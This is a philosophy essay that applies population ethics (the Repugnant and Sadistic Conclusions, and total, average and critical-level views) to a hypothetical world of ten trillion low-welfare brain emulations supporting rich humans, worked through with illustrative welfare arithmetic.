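Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compares welfare to milk. A vast heap of bottles can hold a great deal of milk even if each bottle holds only a drop. He adds that anyone who thinks each life worth living makes the world in one way better seems to reach the same conclusion, not only people who want to maximise a sum.

### Ten trillion emulations

This example compares two worlds, using invented numbers on a scale where 100 is an excellent life and 1 is a life barely worth living. The humans do better in the second world because they own much of what the emulations' economy depends on.

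| | Humans | Emulations | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only world | 10 billion at 80 | None | 8 × 10¹¹ (0.8 trillion) |
| Emulation world | 10 billion at 100 | 10 trillion at 1 | 1.1 × 10¹³ (11 trillion) |

On the total view, the emulation world is almost 14 times as good. The humans' gain has little to do with this, since it adds only 0.2 trillion points and the emulations add 10 trillion. If e is the emulations' average welfare, the emulation world is better when

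10¹² + 10¹³ × e > 8 × 10¹¹

which is true if e is above −0.02. So nearly everything depends on whether the average is positive or negative. At an average of −1, the emulation world would total −9 trillion, and an empty universe would be better.

### How close is this to Parfit's case?

The emulation population is large enough for the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion lives at a welfare level of 80 have the same total welfare as 800 billion at a level of 1, and the emulation world has more than 12 times that many.

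Parfit's argument only requires that a large enough population be imaginable, and some philosophers have thought that a real one could never get that big. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues mention the argument that theories that imply the conclusion might therefore agree, in every choice we actually face, with theories that avoid it. That argument is less reassuring if minds can be copied as fast as factories build hardware for them.

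In other respects the emulation world is quite different. Parfit's large population contains nobody who is well off, whereas here one person in a thousand has an excellent life. The emulations also do the work that makes those people rich. Calling this exploitation would be a complaint about the relationship between the two groups, and it would apply just as well if there were only a hundred emulations.

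The low welfare is also an assumption. McCluskey, replying to Hanson in *Turning the Repugnant Conclusion into Utopia* (Bayesian Investor Blog, 2009), argued that designers could make a software mind that is very happy even when it has barely enough computing power to live on. He attributed the link between poverty and misery to evolution, which made creatures that suffer when they have fewer resources than they evolved to use. If the emulations' welfare averaged 50, the total for the emulation world would be 501 trillion, and few people would call that world repugnant.

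Even if the average is 1, it matters what those lives contain. Parfit describes several versions of his large population, which he calls Z. In Short-Lived Z, people might live for one happy day or one ecstatic hour. In Roller-Coaster Z, lives are long and include things as good as anything in the best lives, but nearly as much bad as good. In Drab Z, hardly anything good or bad happens, and the pleasures are muzak and potatoes.

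The emulation world would be a mixture of the short-lived and roller-coaster versions of the Repugnant Conclusion. A contented short-term copy has a good life that ends after an hour. A longer-lived lawyer might score −1.6 for each of 12 working hours and 5 for each of four free hours, for a daily total of 0.8. Parfit thought the short-lived version significantly less repugnant than the others, because it would still contain some of the best things in life, and he didn't discuss the roller-coaster version. He built his argument on the drab version, Drab Z, which he thought would suit only beings much simpler than us, because people like us would either compose poems in their heads, as some prisoners have done in solitary confinement, or find such a life worse than nothing. An emulation has a human mind, so it is unlikely to have a drab life unless it has been edited to be simpler.

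### When the average is barely above zero

Ten trillion emulations wouldn't all have a welfare of exactly 1. Suppose their welfare follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. About 46 per cent of them, or 4.6 trillion, then have lives below neutral, which is 460 bad lives for every human. The bad lives add up to −35 trillion points and the good ones to 45 trillion, so the total is still 10 trillion. Almost ten billion emulations, about as many as there are humans, would be below −30.

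On the total view, none of this makes the outcome worse than one in which every emulation has a welfare of 1. But the emulation world would become worse than the human-only world if we gave slightly more weight to the badly off, for example by counting welfare below neutral 1.3 times as much as welfare above it.

The real distribution could have a longer tail of bad lives than a bell curve. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. They think designers could build new kinds of minds without this imbalance, but an unedited emulation would inherit it from its original.

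Average welfare would be hard to predict, because copies of the same person tend to have similar lives. Suppose everyone in a clan has the same welfare, the clans are equally large, and each clan's welfare is an independent draw from the bell curve above. With 1,000 clans, the good and bad draws mostly cancel out, and the chance that the emulation world is worse than the human-only world is less than one in a thousand. If ten clans do nearly all the work, the chance is about 37 per cent.

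We could also be wrong about the neutral level. If it were 1.02 points higher on this scale than we thought, the emulation world would lose its whole advantage. Survey estimates of the neutral level differ by much more than that.

A world with low average welfare can also contain terrible lives. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius gave the name "Very Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that such a world can be better than one where everyone thrives. On this view, for any equal population with very high welfare and any number of lives with very negative welfare, adding enough lives barely worth living to the terrible ones would produce a better population than the thriving one.

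The emulation world can easily be adjusted to fit. Suppose 100 billion of the emulations are at −80, so that ten people are in torment for every human, and the other 9.9 trillion are still at 1. The total is 2.9 trillion, more than three times that of the human-only world. Without the humans, it is still 1.9 trillion.

In *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) replies that very negative lives needn't contain any torment. If an ordinary 80-year life sums to −1, a similar life lasting many centuries would eventually become very negative without a single terrible day. He thinks we are disturbed by the thought of someone suffering terribly at a particular moment, and a theory could give intense suffering extra weight and still rank outcomes by their total.

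His reply works for Anna, whose days are only slightly bad but who might run for a thousand subjective years. It doesn't work for Bostrom's runner on the treadmill or for test copies that experience a botched edit. They would suffer terribly at particular moments, so anyone who accepts Tännsjö's suggestion has to count their pain more heavily, and even a little extra weight would be enough for it to outweigh ten trillion lives at 1.

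### Accepting the conclusion

Tännsjö thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is true and dislikes its name. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, calls it one of the few real theorems of ethics. Both defend it partly by imagining a world where people with good lives are added and the existing inhabitants also gain, but Huemer has other arguments that bear more directly on copying.

Huemer's simplest argument is that worthwhile lives are good and more of a good thing is better. Some goods lose value as we get more of them. A thirteenth trip to Paris is less exciting than the first, and an extra $100 means little to a millionaire. His explanation is that the extra trip or money adds less to how well someone's life goes. Welfare can't lose value for that reason, because each extra point of welfare adds the same amount of welfare.

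Copies are a hard case for this argument. A thousand copies of Ruth who enjoy the same contract on the same morning are about as repetitive as lives can be. Huemer would presumably answer that the thousandth copy enjoys it as much as the first. Someone who values variety could say that the thousandth copy adds little value. But few people think that misery matters less when there is more of it, so that person would have to explain why a thousand copies of Anna who dread the same contract are a thousand times as bad as one.

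Huemer's second argument seems almost made for short-term copies. He compares two ways of enjoying ten minutes:

- Sue watches a music video for five minutes and eats a cucumber sandwich for the next five.
- Sue watches the video and then ceases to exist, and Mary, who is exactly like her, pops into existence and eats the sandwich.

Huemer thinks these are equally good, because each five minutes contains the same enjoyment whoever has it. He also thinks that ten minutes at a welfare level of 10 are at least as good as five minutes at 20. Together, these claims imply that doubling the number of people makes up for halving their welfare. If we do this six times, ten billion people at 80 become 640 billion people at 1.25, and on his view the outcome is no worse.

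In Hanson's world, employers would constantly replace one copy with another, as Mary replaces Sue. Someone who thinks that a copy's ending is like forgetting a party can agree with Huemer that nothing is lost. But if death is bad in itself, replacing Sue with Mary for the ten minutes is worse than letting Sue continue. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a rapid turnover of minds would then add more of this badness per year of life. The total value of a population of short-term copies could therefore be much lower than the pleasantness of their hours suggests.

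Tännsjö, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, holds that we ought to produce a better world if we can do so without killing anyone, breaking promises or violating any other moral constraint. He would therefore have to recommend the emulation world in the table if creating it wronged nobody. But accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't commit him to any particular view of how good emulations' lives would be. If he thought their average welfare was −0.1, he would have to oppose the same world.

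### Can we trust our reaction to such numbers?

Huemer thinks the conclusion seems repugnant partly because we can't picture large numbers. He tells a joke about a man who panics when an astronomer says the sun will burn out in five billion years, then relaxes when the astronomer repeats the figure, because he had thought it was five million. People also underestimate what small amounts add up to. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if it were folded in half 50 times, but most of us would guess less than a hundred feet.

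Parfit was not convinced. He agreed that people often fail to grasp large numbers, as when they underestimate what natural selection can do in millions of years. But he thought we don't need to picture ten trillion people to understand the claim that no number of barely good lives would be better than many excellent ones. I find this only partly satisfying, because we can understand a claim and still believe it for bad reasons.

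We may also be judging the two worlds by asking which we would rather live in. Everyone would rather be a human with a welfare of 80 than an emulation with a welfare of 1. Tännsjö proposes a fairer test, comparing the certainty of living in the large population with a small chance of living in the small one and otherwise not existing. The emulation world has about a thousand times as many people as the human-only world. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them would have an expected welfare of 1.1 in the emulation world. In the human-only world, they would have one chance in a thousand of a life at 80, for an expected welfare of 0.08. This favours the emulation world only if not existing counts as zero for the person who doesn't exist, which critics of the total view don't accept.

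Huemer also thinks we are biased towards people who already exist. Suppose a couple with two children ask a friend whether to have a third, who would have a good life but make theirs slightly worse. The friend advises against it, which seems reasonable. Twenty years later, everything has turned out as expected, and the friend says at dinner, in front of the third child, Sally, that it would have been better if she had never been born. This sounds outrageous, although the friend has only repeated the advice in the past tense. Similarly, we can easily say that it would be better if ten trillion emulations did not exist, and it would be harder to say this to a copy of Ruth. But this bias could also make people too reluctant to admit that Anna's copies should never have been created.

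Huemer's suggestion that we can't reliably tell a life at 2 from a life at −1 is his most awkward for anyone who likes the emulation world. He means it as a reason to distrust our revulsion, since we may be picturing slightly bad lives instead of slightly good ones. But it is also a reason to distrust approval, because the emulation world totals 21 trillion if every emulation is at 2 and −9 trillion if every emulation is at −1. If Huemer is right, a supporter of the total view who looks closely at an emulation's life may be unable to say which of these worlds it belongs to.

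### The loss of the best things in life

Parfit kept looking for a way to reject the conclusion. The argument he most wanted to answer starts with one population and repeatedly makes it somewhat larger, with slightly lower welfare. Each new population seems better than the one before it, and eventually everyone has a life barely worth living. If each change is an improvement, the last world must be better than the first.

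Parfit's answer is that such comparisons are often imprecise. We can't say that Einstein was a greater genius than Bach, or Bach than Einstein. But they weren't exactly equal either, since a slightly better Bach wouldn't necessarily have been a greater genius than Einstein. Parfit calls such things imprecisely equally good. Two things can each be imprecisely as good as a third even though one of them is better than the other. For example, life as a doctor might be imprecisely as good as life as a fairly successful writer, and also as life as a slightly less successful one, although the first writer's life is better than the second's.

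Parfit therefore denies that each larger population is better than the last. He thinks it is at most imprecisely as good, and that many such steps can lead to a world that is clearly worse. The falling wages of the contract lawyers look rather like these steps. As 1,000 comfortable lawyers become 2,500 and then 6,667, each round adds people and takes away a little leisure. Someone who agrees with Parfit could say that no single round made things clearly worse, but that the end result is much worse than the start.

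He writes that a world where everyone is at level 2 would have no art or science, no deep love or friendship, and no achievement such as bringing up children well. He thinks that enough lives containing these things are better than any number of lives that are much less good. This view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but Huemer thinks it has absurd results. Parfit once used Mozart as his example of the best things in life. Huemer replies that Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, and other composers are only slightly worse than Haydn, all the way down to Enya. He doesn't see where in that sequence a loss could be so great that no amount of anything else would make up for it.

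Even if Parfit is right, his objection doesn't obviously apply to the emulation world. The humans at 100 still have art, love and children. The emulations may have little free time, but they are copies of exceptionally able people, and many do demanding work with friends. Tännsjö says that if he has to imagine a large population at 1, he prefers one in which people can have the best things in life but must work very hard for them. That is a fair description of Hanson's emulations. Parfit also accepted that a world is better if it raises the welfare of everyone who would have existed anyway and adds others whose lives are worth living.

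His objection would be much stronger if the humans died out, or if competition removed the emulations' friendships and curiosity as Alexander fears, because nobody would be left who had the best things in life.

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander objects to the Repugnant Conclusion because people have to be sadder and poorer than they could have been, just to fit in as many others as possible. He doesn't think we can harm potential people by not creating them. In the emulation world, humans are richer than they would otherwise have been, so his objection applies only to people who become worse off during the transition, such as the first emulated lawyers who refuse to copy themselves for low wages.

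### Must a good theory avoid it?

In a joint statement, Zuber and colleagues agree that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate. The 29 signatories include Tännsjö and many other well-known philosophers and economists, and they explicitly neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion itself. They are responding to the kind of argument in which a critic rejects the total view, along with whatever it implies about emulations, simply because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

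They agreed for different reasons. Some think the conclusion is true. Others suspect that "a life worth living" has no clear meaning outside a particular context, in which case the conclusion may not be well defined. That would undermine any calculation that depends on whether an average is above −0.02. The signatories also quote a late paper in which Parfit called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", on the grounds that we can't justifiably reject strong arguments merely by saying their conclusions are implausible.

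Some readers disliked the paper's joint-statement format. In a forum discussion, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for…* (2021), one commenter detected a "problematic whiff of an appeal to authority", and another asked how anyone could know that 30 equally prominent people wouldn't sign the opposite statement. Dean Spears, one of the signatories, answered that the paper takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other fields.

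The commenters are right that a list of names is not an argument. The better reason to distrust the shortcut is that any theory which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must give up some other very plausible principle, according to formal proofs reported in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022). So a critic of the emulation world needs to say which principle to give up, or find something wrong with that world besides its resemblance to Z.

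### Do the workers have to be the ones who benefit?

People often picture the Repugnant Conclusion as a crowd of exhausted labourers at the edge of starvation. *Thoughts on the Repugnant Conclusion*, a forum post, objects that this picture conflates two jobs, producing a society's wealth and living the lives that make the society valuable. Humans now do both, but in future, machines that feel nothing might produce the wealth while other minds enjoy it. The post compares this to an AI designed to maximise the number of paperclips, which has no reason to build its mining robots out of paperclips.

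The idea implies that to get the most welfare from a given amount of matter, we should find the smallest mind that counts and make as many as we can. The post accepts that this might mean a universe full of ecstatic shrimp. One reply calls this "Happy Goo" and treats it as a reason to stop trying to maximise conscious states at all.

Still, the post is right that the total view implies only that the emulation world is better than the human-only world, not that a Malthusian population of workers is the best outcome. Someone who controlled all the hardware and wanted the greatest sum of welfare wouldn't use it to run tired emulated lawyers if unconscious software could draft the contracts. But nobody controls all the hardware in Hanson's scenario. Emulations exist there because their work pays for the hardware they run on, and a mind that only enjoyed itself would have no income to pay for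 its own.

Rich humans could pay for such minds. In Hanson's example of John Smith, each emulation costs $1 a year. At that price, a human could keep 100 emulations on permanent holiday for $100 a year. If all ten billion humans did so and each of these emulations had a welfare of 50, they would add 50 trillion points, five times as much as all ten trillion workers.

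## How do average and critical-level views judge the same world?

On the total view, the emulation world in the last example is almost 14 times as good as the human-only world. On the average and critical-level views, it is much worse, even though nobody in it has a bad life and every human is better off.

On the average view, an outcome is better the higher its welfare per person:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

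The human-only world has ten billion people at 80, so its average is 80. In the emulation world the humans rise to 100, but ten trillion emulations at 1 pull the average down to about 1.1.

On the critical-level view, adding someone improves an outcome only if their welfare exceeds a fixed positive level, c. We subtract c from each person's welfare and add up the results:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

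Suppose c is 5. Each person in the human-only world then contributes 75 points, for a total of 0.75 trillion. In the emulation world, each human contributes 95 points, but each emulation contributes −4. The total is about −39 trillion, which is worse than an empty universe's score of zero.

| View | Human-only world | Emulation world | Average welfare the emulations need to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
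| Total | 0.8 trillion | 11 trillion | −0.02 |
| Critical-level, with c = 5 | 0.75 trillion | −39 trillion | 4.98 |
| Average | 80 | 1.1 | 79.98 |

There are a thousand emulations for every human, so the 20 points each human gains make up for a shortfall of 0.02 points per emulation. Without making the world worse, the emulations can be 0.02 points below zero on the total view, below 5 on the critical-level view, and below 80, the average before they arrived, on the average view. The average view therefore works like a critical-level view whose level changes with the average of the existing population. Emulations at 50 would make the world better on the first two views and worse on the average view.

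### Why set the level above neutral?

The economists Blackorby and Donaldson first set out the critical-level view in *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984) and later developed it with Walter Bossert. A positive critical level blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. If the critical level c is 5, a population of lives at welfare 1 can never be good, however large it is, because each life subtracts 4 points from the total.

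The average view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, so Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson needed another reason to prefer a fixed critical level. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001), they imagine a group of people who leave Earth on a spaceship, settle a distant planet and lose contact, so neither group can affect the other. When the colonists compare two policies, it seems they should be able to ignore everyone on Earth. Given a few basic conditions, only critical-level theories, including versions that give extra weight to the badly off, always allow this. A critical level of zero leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, so Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson choose a positive one.

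The critical level is the minimum well-being we should accept for a new person, so creating someone whose life is worth living but falls below that level makes the world worse. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, reply that people who never exist have no interests, so they lose nothing if we don't create them. The translator who joined Armstrong and Hanson's discussion, and saw no point in creating someone else to live the same life, seemed to think this way.

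A critical-level view doesn't recommend switching off emulations whose lifetime welfare is below the critical level. Suppose the critical level c is 2, and two emulations have lifetime welfare of 4 and 1. The outcome is worth (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If switching off the second emulation early reduced its lifetime welfare to 0, the outcome would be worth 0. If the second emulation had never existed, the outcome would be worth 2. So it would have been better not to create the second emulation, but switching it off makes the outcome worse.

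This leaves open how high the critical level should be. If the level is 5, ten trillion people at 5.1 are worth a trillion points, which is more than ten billion people at 80. Many people would find that nearly as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion. If it is 30, creating an emulation at 29 would be bad, even though its life would be almost a third as good as an excellent one. One way to choose a level is to imagine particular lives in detail and ask which we would be glad to see added if nobody else were affected. But people will disagree, and raising the level by one point lowers the value of the emulation world by ten trillion points, more than 13 times the value of the human-only world.

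### One long life or a thousand short ones

Both formulas use the welfare of whole lives, so their results can change when short-term copies replace one longer-lived emulation. Suppose an emulation runs for 1,000 days and its life is worth 10 points. On the critical-level view, if c is 5, that life adds 5 points. If a thousand copies each live one of those days instead, each life is worth 0.01 points and together they subtract 4,990, although the days are just as pleasant. On the total view, the two arrangements are equally good.

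If we set the critical level with human lifetimes in mind, nearly all the short-term copies in Hanson's world would fall below it, however much they enjoyed their hour of life.

Counting a whole copy clan as one person would reverse both verdicts. If the ten trillion emulations belonged to 1,000 equal clans, each clan would have a welfare of ten billion. On the critical-level view, we would subtract the critical level once per clan instead of once per copy, so the emulation world would be worth about 11 trillion points. On the average view, welfare per person would rise from 80 to about 1,100. But copies that work side by side don't feel each other's pleasure, so it is hard to see them as one extremely happy person.

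### A range of critical levels

Someone who can't defend 5 over 4 or 6 might conclude that no single level is correct. On a critical-range view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better at every critical level within some range. If the range runs from 0 to 10, the emulation world is better than the human-only world when the emulations are above 9.98, worse when they are below −0.02, and neither better nor worse in between.

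The two worlds are not equally good either. If they were, raising every emulation from 1 to 2 would make the emulation world better, but at 2 it is still neither better nor worse. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show in *The structure of critical sets* that, under plausible conditions, the levels at which adding someone makes the world neither better nor worse must form an unbroken interval. If 2 and 8 are such levels, then 5 must be too.

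This is an appealing answer for anyone who finds both the 11 trillion and the −39 trillion hard to believe. However, the range can hide serious losses. Suppose the emulations were at 5, and their arrival reduced every human from 80 to 0. At a critical level of 0, the emulations would add 50 trillion points, far more than the 0.8 trillion the humans lost. At a critical level of 10, they would subtract 50 trillion, in addition to the humans' loss. So on this view we couldn't say the change made things worse, even though it took away everything that made ten billion lives good.

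Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, doubts that people who judge outcomes only by welfare have a good reason to call two outcomes incomparable. If we can compare the welfare of any two individuals, he doesn't see why we couldn't compare a population of excellent lives with one of barely good lives. Parfit's example of the doctor and the two writers suggests a reason, because even the comparison between individual lives is imprecise in that example.

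### Choosing misery over modest happiness

The best-known objection to a positive critical level is what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. It is the claim that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. Suppose we have to add one of two groups to the human-only world, and c is 5:

- Ten trillion emulations at 1 subtract 4 points each, or 40 trillion in all.
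- 100 billion emulations at −100 subtract 105 points each, or 10.5 trillion in all.

So it is better to create 100 billion people in torment than ten trillion whose lives are worth living. The same holds for whole worlds. A world containing only ten billion people at −100 is worth −1.05 trillion, while one containing only the ten trillion emulations is worth −40 trillion.

Blackorby and his co-authors accept this. They point out that, on their view, replacing a population of bad lives with an equal number of slightly good ones is an improvement. But each further person at that level makes things a little worse, so adding enough of them must produce an outcome worse than the original population. Anyone who agrees that each addition is slightly bad should expect that result.

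They add that the comparison won't matter if an outcome with an average above the critical level is available, because that outcome would be better than either. The human-only world is such an outcome, so someone who could choose it would not have to pick between the two groups.

That defence is weaker in Hanson's scenario, where nobody is in charge. Suppose a government can't prevent emulations, but before the copying starts it can impose rules so brutal that only 100 billion emulations will ever exist, each with a welfare of −100. Without the rules, there will be ten trillion, each with a welfare of 1. If c is 5, the critical-level view implies that the government should impose the rules. That seems clearly wrong, and someone might actually face this choice.

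Another of Arrhenius's objections doesn't involve bad lives. Suppose we raised every emulation's welfare from 1 to 4 and also created ten times as many emulations. Average and total welfare would both rise, and everyone would be better off than anyone was before. Yet the emulations' contribution to the critical-level total would fall from −40 trillion to −100 trillion.

Blackorby and colleagues describe a fix that uses the critical-level formula only when average welfare is above c. It ranks outcomes by average welfare when the average is between 0 and c, and by total welfare when the average is below 0. Any outcome in a higher band is better than any outcome in a lower one. A world of emulations at welfare level 1 would then always be better than a world of people in torment. The emulations in our example would still need a welfare level of 4.98 to break even. But a world's band depends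 on the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so the colonists would again need to know about Earth. Blackorby and colleagues therefore prefer the original version, even though it has sadistic results.

### What the average view does with other people's lives

The average view also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding ten billion people at −70 to the human-only world lowers its average to 5, while adding ten trillion emulations at 1 lowers it to about 1.08, so the view prefers adding the people at −70. But it never ranks a world of only negative lives above a world of only positive ones, since a positive average is always higher than a negative one.

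When the average is already negative, adding bad lives can raise it. If two people are at 6 and −14, their average is −4, and adding someone at −2 raises it to about −3.3. Arrhenius quotes a case from Parfit called Hell Three, in which tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing. The tyrants truthfully promise that any children these people have will suffer slightly less than their parents. On the average view, these people ought to have the children. If a world contained only ten trillion emulations at −10, creating ten trillion more at −9 would improve it by the same view, although it would nearly double the total misery.

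The average view also makes what we should do depend on the welfare of people we can't affect. Blackorby and colleagues give the example of a parent with welfare 6 whose disabled child would have a neutral life, at 0, without extra help. The parent can spend money to raise that child's welfare to 5, or leave it at 0 and have a second child with welfare 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid. If Euclid's welfare was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so on the average view the parent should help the first child. If it was −10, the average is about 0.33 with one child and 0.5 with two, so the parent should have the second. Yet Euclid's welfare seems irrelevant to what the parent should do.

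Emulations raise the same problem on a larger scale. About 100 billion humans have ever lived. If those past lives averaged 10, including them lowers the human-only world's average from 80 to about 16.4, and adding emulations at 20 would raise it. If they averaged 40, the average is about 43.6, and adding the same emulations would lower it. So on the average view, we can't tell whether a population of emulations would be good without knowing how happy people were in the past.

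### Letting extra people count for less

Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. Thomas Hurka introduced the idea in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng later gave it a precise form:

V = (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) × average welfare

Here k is between 0 and 1, and the sum in brackets replaces population size. The sum grows almost as fast as the number of people at first, then levels off at 1 / (1 − k), so the formula ranks small populations much as the total view does and very large ones much as the average view does.

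Which world is better depends on where the sum levels off. If it levels off at 100 billion, the human-only world is worth about 0.76 trillion and the emulation world about 0.11 trillion. If it levels off at a trillion, they are worth about 0.8 trillion and 1.1 trillion. Blackorby and colleagues object that anyone who holds such a view has to decide which numbers count as large. They say this is very hard to do without thinking about how many people the universe can support, which would confuse how good a population is with how big it can get.

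Ng's formula also has sadistic results. Arrhenius sets k at 0.9 and starts with one person at welfare 100. Adding two people at welfare 1 gives a value of about 92, but adding one person at welfare −1 gives about 94.

Theodore Sider suggested reducing the weight of individuals instead. His formula ranks people from best off to worst off and gives each one less weight than the person before. People with bad lives are ranked separately. If the weights fall to almost nothing within the first few billion people, the humans' rise from 80 to 100 matters a great deal and the emulations hardly matter, so the emulation world is better even if all ten trillion emulations are at −1. The formula also favours inequality, because a small gain for someone better off can outweigh a much larger loss for someone worse off. Sider rejected it for that reason.

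### Counting the mammals

If the average view really has to include everyone who ever lives, humans may be a tiny minority. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, work out what happens when a large background population exists whatever we do. Suppose there are N individuals in the background with average welfare b, and we add n people. The average changes by

[(w₁ − b) + (w₂ − b) + … + (wₙ − b)] / (N + n)

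If N is far larger than n, the denominator is almost the same whichever people we add, so only the numerator matters. The numerator is the critical-level formula with c equal to b. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view and variable-value views both converge to a critical-level view as the background population grows.

Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. This assumes that 100 billion wild mammals were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year for 66 million years. There would be 66,000 of these animals for every emulation. Most lived short lives, so Tarsney and Thomas think their average welfare was probably close to zero. If it was exactly zero, counting them lowers the emulations' break-even point on the average view from 79.98 to about −0.02, the same as on the total view.

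Someone who adopted the average view to keep living standards high would therefore be comparing emulations with mice. If the mammals averaged −1, the break-even point would be about −1.02, and ten trillion emulations with slightly bad lives would count as an improvement.

A defender could give simple animals less weight. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons would still leave the equivalent of about 10¹³ individuals. If the average welfare of those individuals were zero, the emulations would break even at about 0.06, so emulations at 1 would still be well above the break-even point. To keep that point near 80, we would have to ignore both animals and past humans.

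We could do that by counting only future lives. But two people who accept this version of the average view and agree on all the facts can work against each other. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that A must create either someone at 0, who will die before B makes a decision, or someone at −1, who will live later. B will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If A creates the person at 0, B can ignore that life and will choose the one person at 6, which gives A an average of 3. If A creates the person at −1, B must count that life and will choose the three people at 5, which gives A an average of 3.5. So A creates the bad life to influence B, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5.

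The large background population makes no difference if the critical level is fixed, because we can then ignore everyone we don't affect. With c at 5, the emulations still need a welfare level of 4.98. If Tarsney and Thomas are right about the mammals, the main disagreement over emulations with a welfare level of 1 is between people who accept a positive critical level and people who don't.

### Can any theory avoid results like these?

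In our example, the humans gain and we add emulations whose lives are worth living. Philosophers use "mere addition" to mean adding lives worth living without making anyone else worse off. If mere addition never makes an outcome worse and the humans' gain makes it better, the emulation world must be better. But on the average and critical-level views, mere addition can make an outcome worse.

There is a good reason to be suspicious of mere addition, which is that it can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose a world has ten billion people with welfare of 80, and ten trillion more are added with welfare of 1. If that isn't worse, then changing the distribution so that everyone has 1.1 looks like an improvement, because total welfare rises and everyone is equally well off. But the result is that ten trillion people with lives barely worth living have replaced ten billion with very good ones.

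Rejecting mere addition isn't enough to solve the problem, though. Arrhenius considers theories that rank every possible population by welfare alone and satisfy three modest principles:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
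- Enough excellent lives can make up for one slightly bad life, when the alternative is for all those people to have lives barely worth living.

He proves that any such theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or an anti-egalitarian conclusion, that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view, the critical-level view and Ng's formula imply the Sadistic Conclusion, and Sider's formula implies the anti-egalitarian one. So the Sadistic Conclusion doesn't by itself discredit the critical-level view's verdict on emulations, any more than the Repugnant Conclusion discredits the total view's.

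The theorem in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) applies even to people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion, because it uses a condition only slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the version that includes terrible lives.

Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that the rivals of the total view don't avoid repugnance either. They say philosophers have missed this because they compare whole populations, whereas in practice we always add people to a world that already contains others. In one of their examples, ten people have a welfare of −10 whatever we do, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at a millionth of a point. Adding the ten brings the average to −0.5, while adding the 10,000 brings it to about −0.01. The average view therefore favours adding the 10,000, while the total view favours adding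 the ten.

The emulation world could be better on the average view in the same way. If the 100 billion humans of the past had averaged −10, the human-only world would average about −1.8 and the emulation world about 1.

A positive critical level avoids this particular result, so Spears and Budolfson extend the idea to tiny benefits for people who already exist. Suppose the ten trillion emulations already exist at welfare level 1, and c is 5. We can create ten billion more humans at 80, which adds 0.75 trillion points. Or we can raise every emulation by 0.1, which adds a trillion, and also create a billion people at −100, which subtracts about 0.1 trillion. The second option is better on the critical-level view, even though it creates a billion terrible lives instead of ten billion very good ones.

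Spears and Budolfson conclude that if every plausible theory has repugnant implications, we shouldn't choose between theories by trying to avoid them. This argument works well against people who reject the total view but accept the average view. It is less convincing against defenders of a critical level, who can say that the emulations in the last example already exist and have a claim to our help. Someone may find it repugnant to create ten trillion barely good lives but reasonable to give up a great deal to make ten trillion existing people slightly happier, though the billion people at −100 would still be hard to justify.

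## Does it matter that rich humans would live beside the emulations?

In the world we have been comparing with a human-only one, ten billion humans each have a welfare of 100 and ten trillion emulations each have a welfare of 1. The humans don't work, and they live on money the emulations earn. Someone could agree that every emulation has a life worth living and still object to that arrangement.

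### How humans could grow rich without wages

Hanson expects all humans to retire soon after emulations arrive. When Klein (2016) asked him in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* whether people and machines might work together instead, he answered that machines very different from humans might leave us many jobs, but emulations are so similar to us that if they are better at any job, they are probably better at most. Humans couldn't compete by accepting lower wages, because food and a house cost more than the computer an emulation needs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about artificial intelligence that can fully replace human labour.

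Humans would own everything at the start, and they would live on what they own. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that emulations would reduce what people could earn from work but raise the total value of land, companies and other capital. Someone with shares in firms that lend to emulations could stop working and still get "richer and richer".

The humans' money would come from lending to emulations such as the contract lawyers. Each lawyer's brain and body cost $25,000 and last five years, during which she repays $6,000 a year. The lenders get back $30,000, a profit of $1,000 a year. If there are a thousand emulations for every human and humans own all the loans, the average human makes $1 million a year from interest alone.

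Alexander pictures the rich humans as a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy". Hanson expects the human share of the world's wealth to fall while total human wealth rises fast, and he calls humans marginal to the new economy. Caplan objects on Econlib that we wouldn't call foragers marginalised if they owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets.

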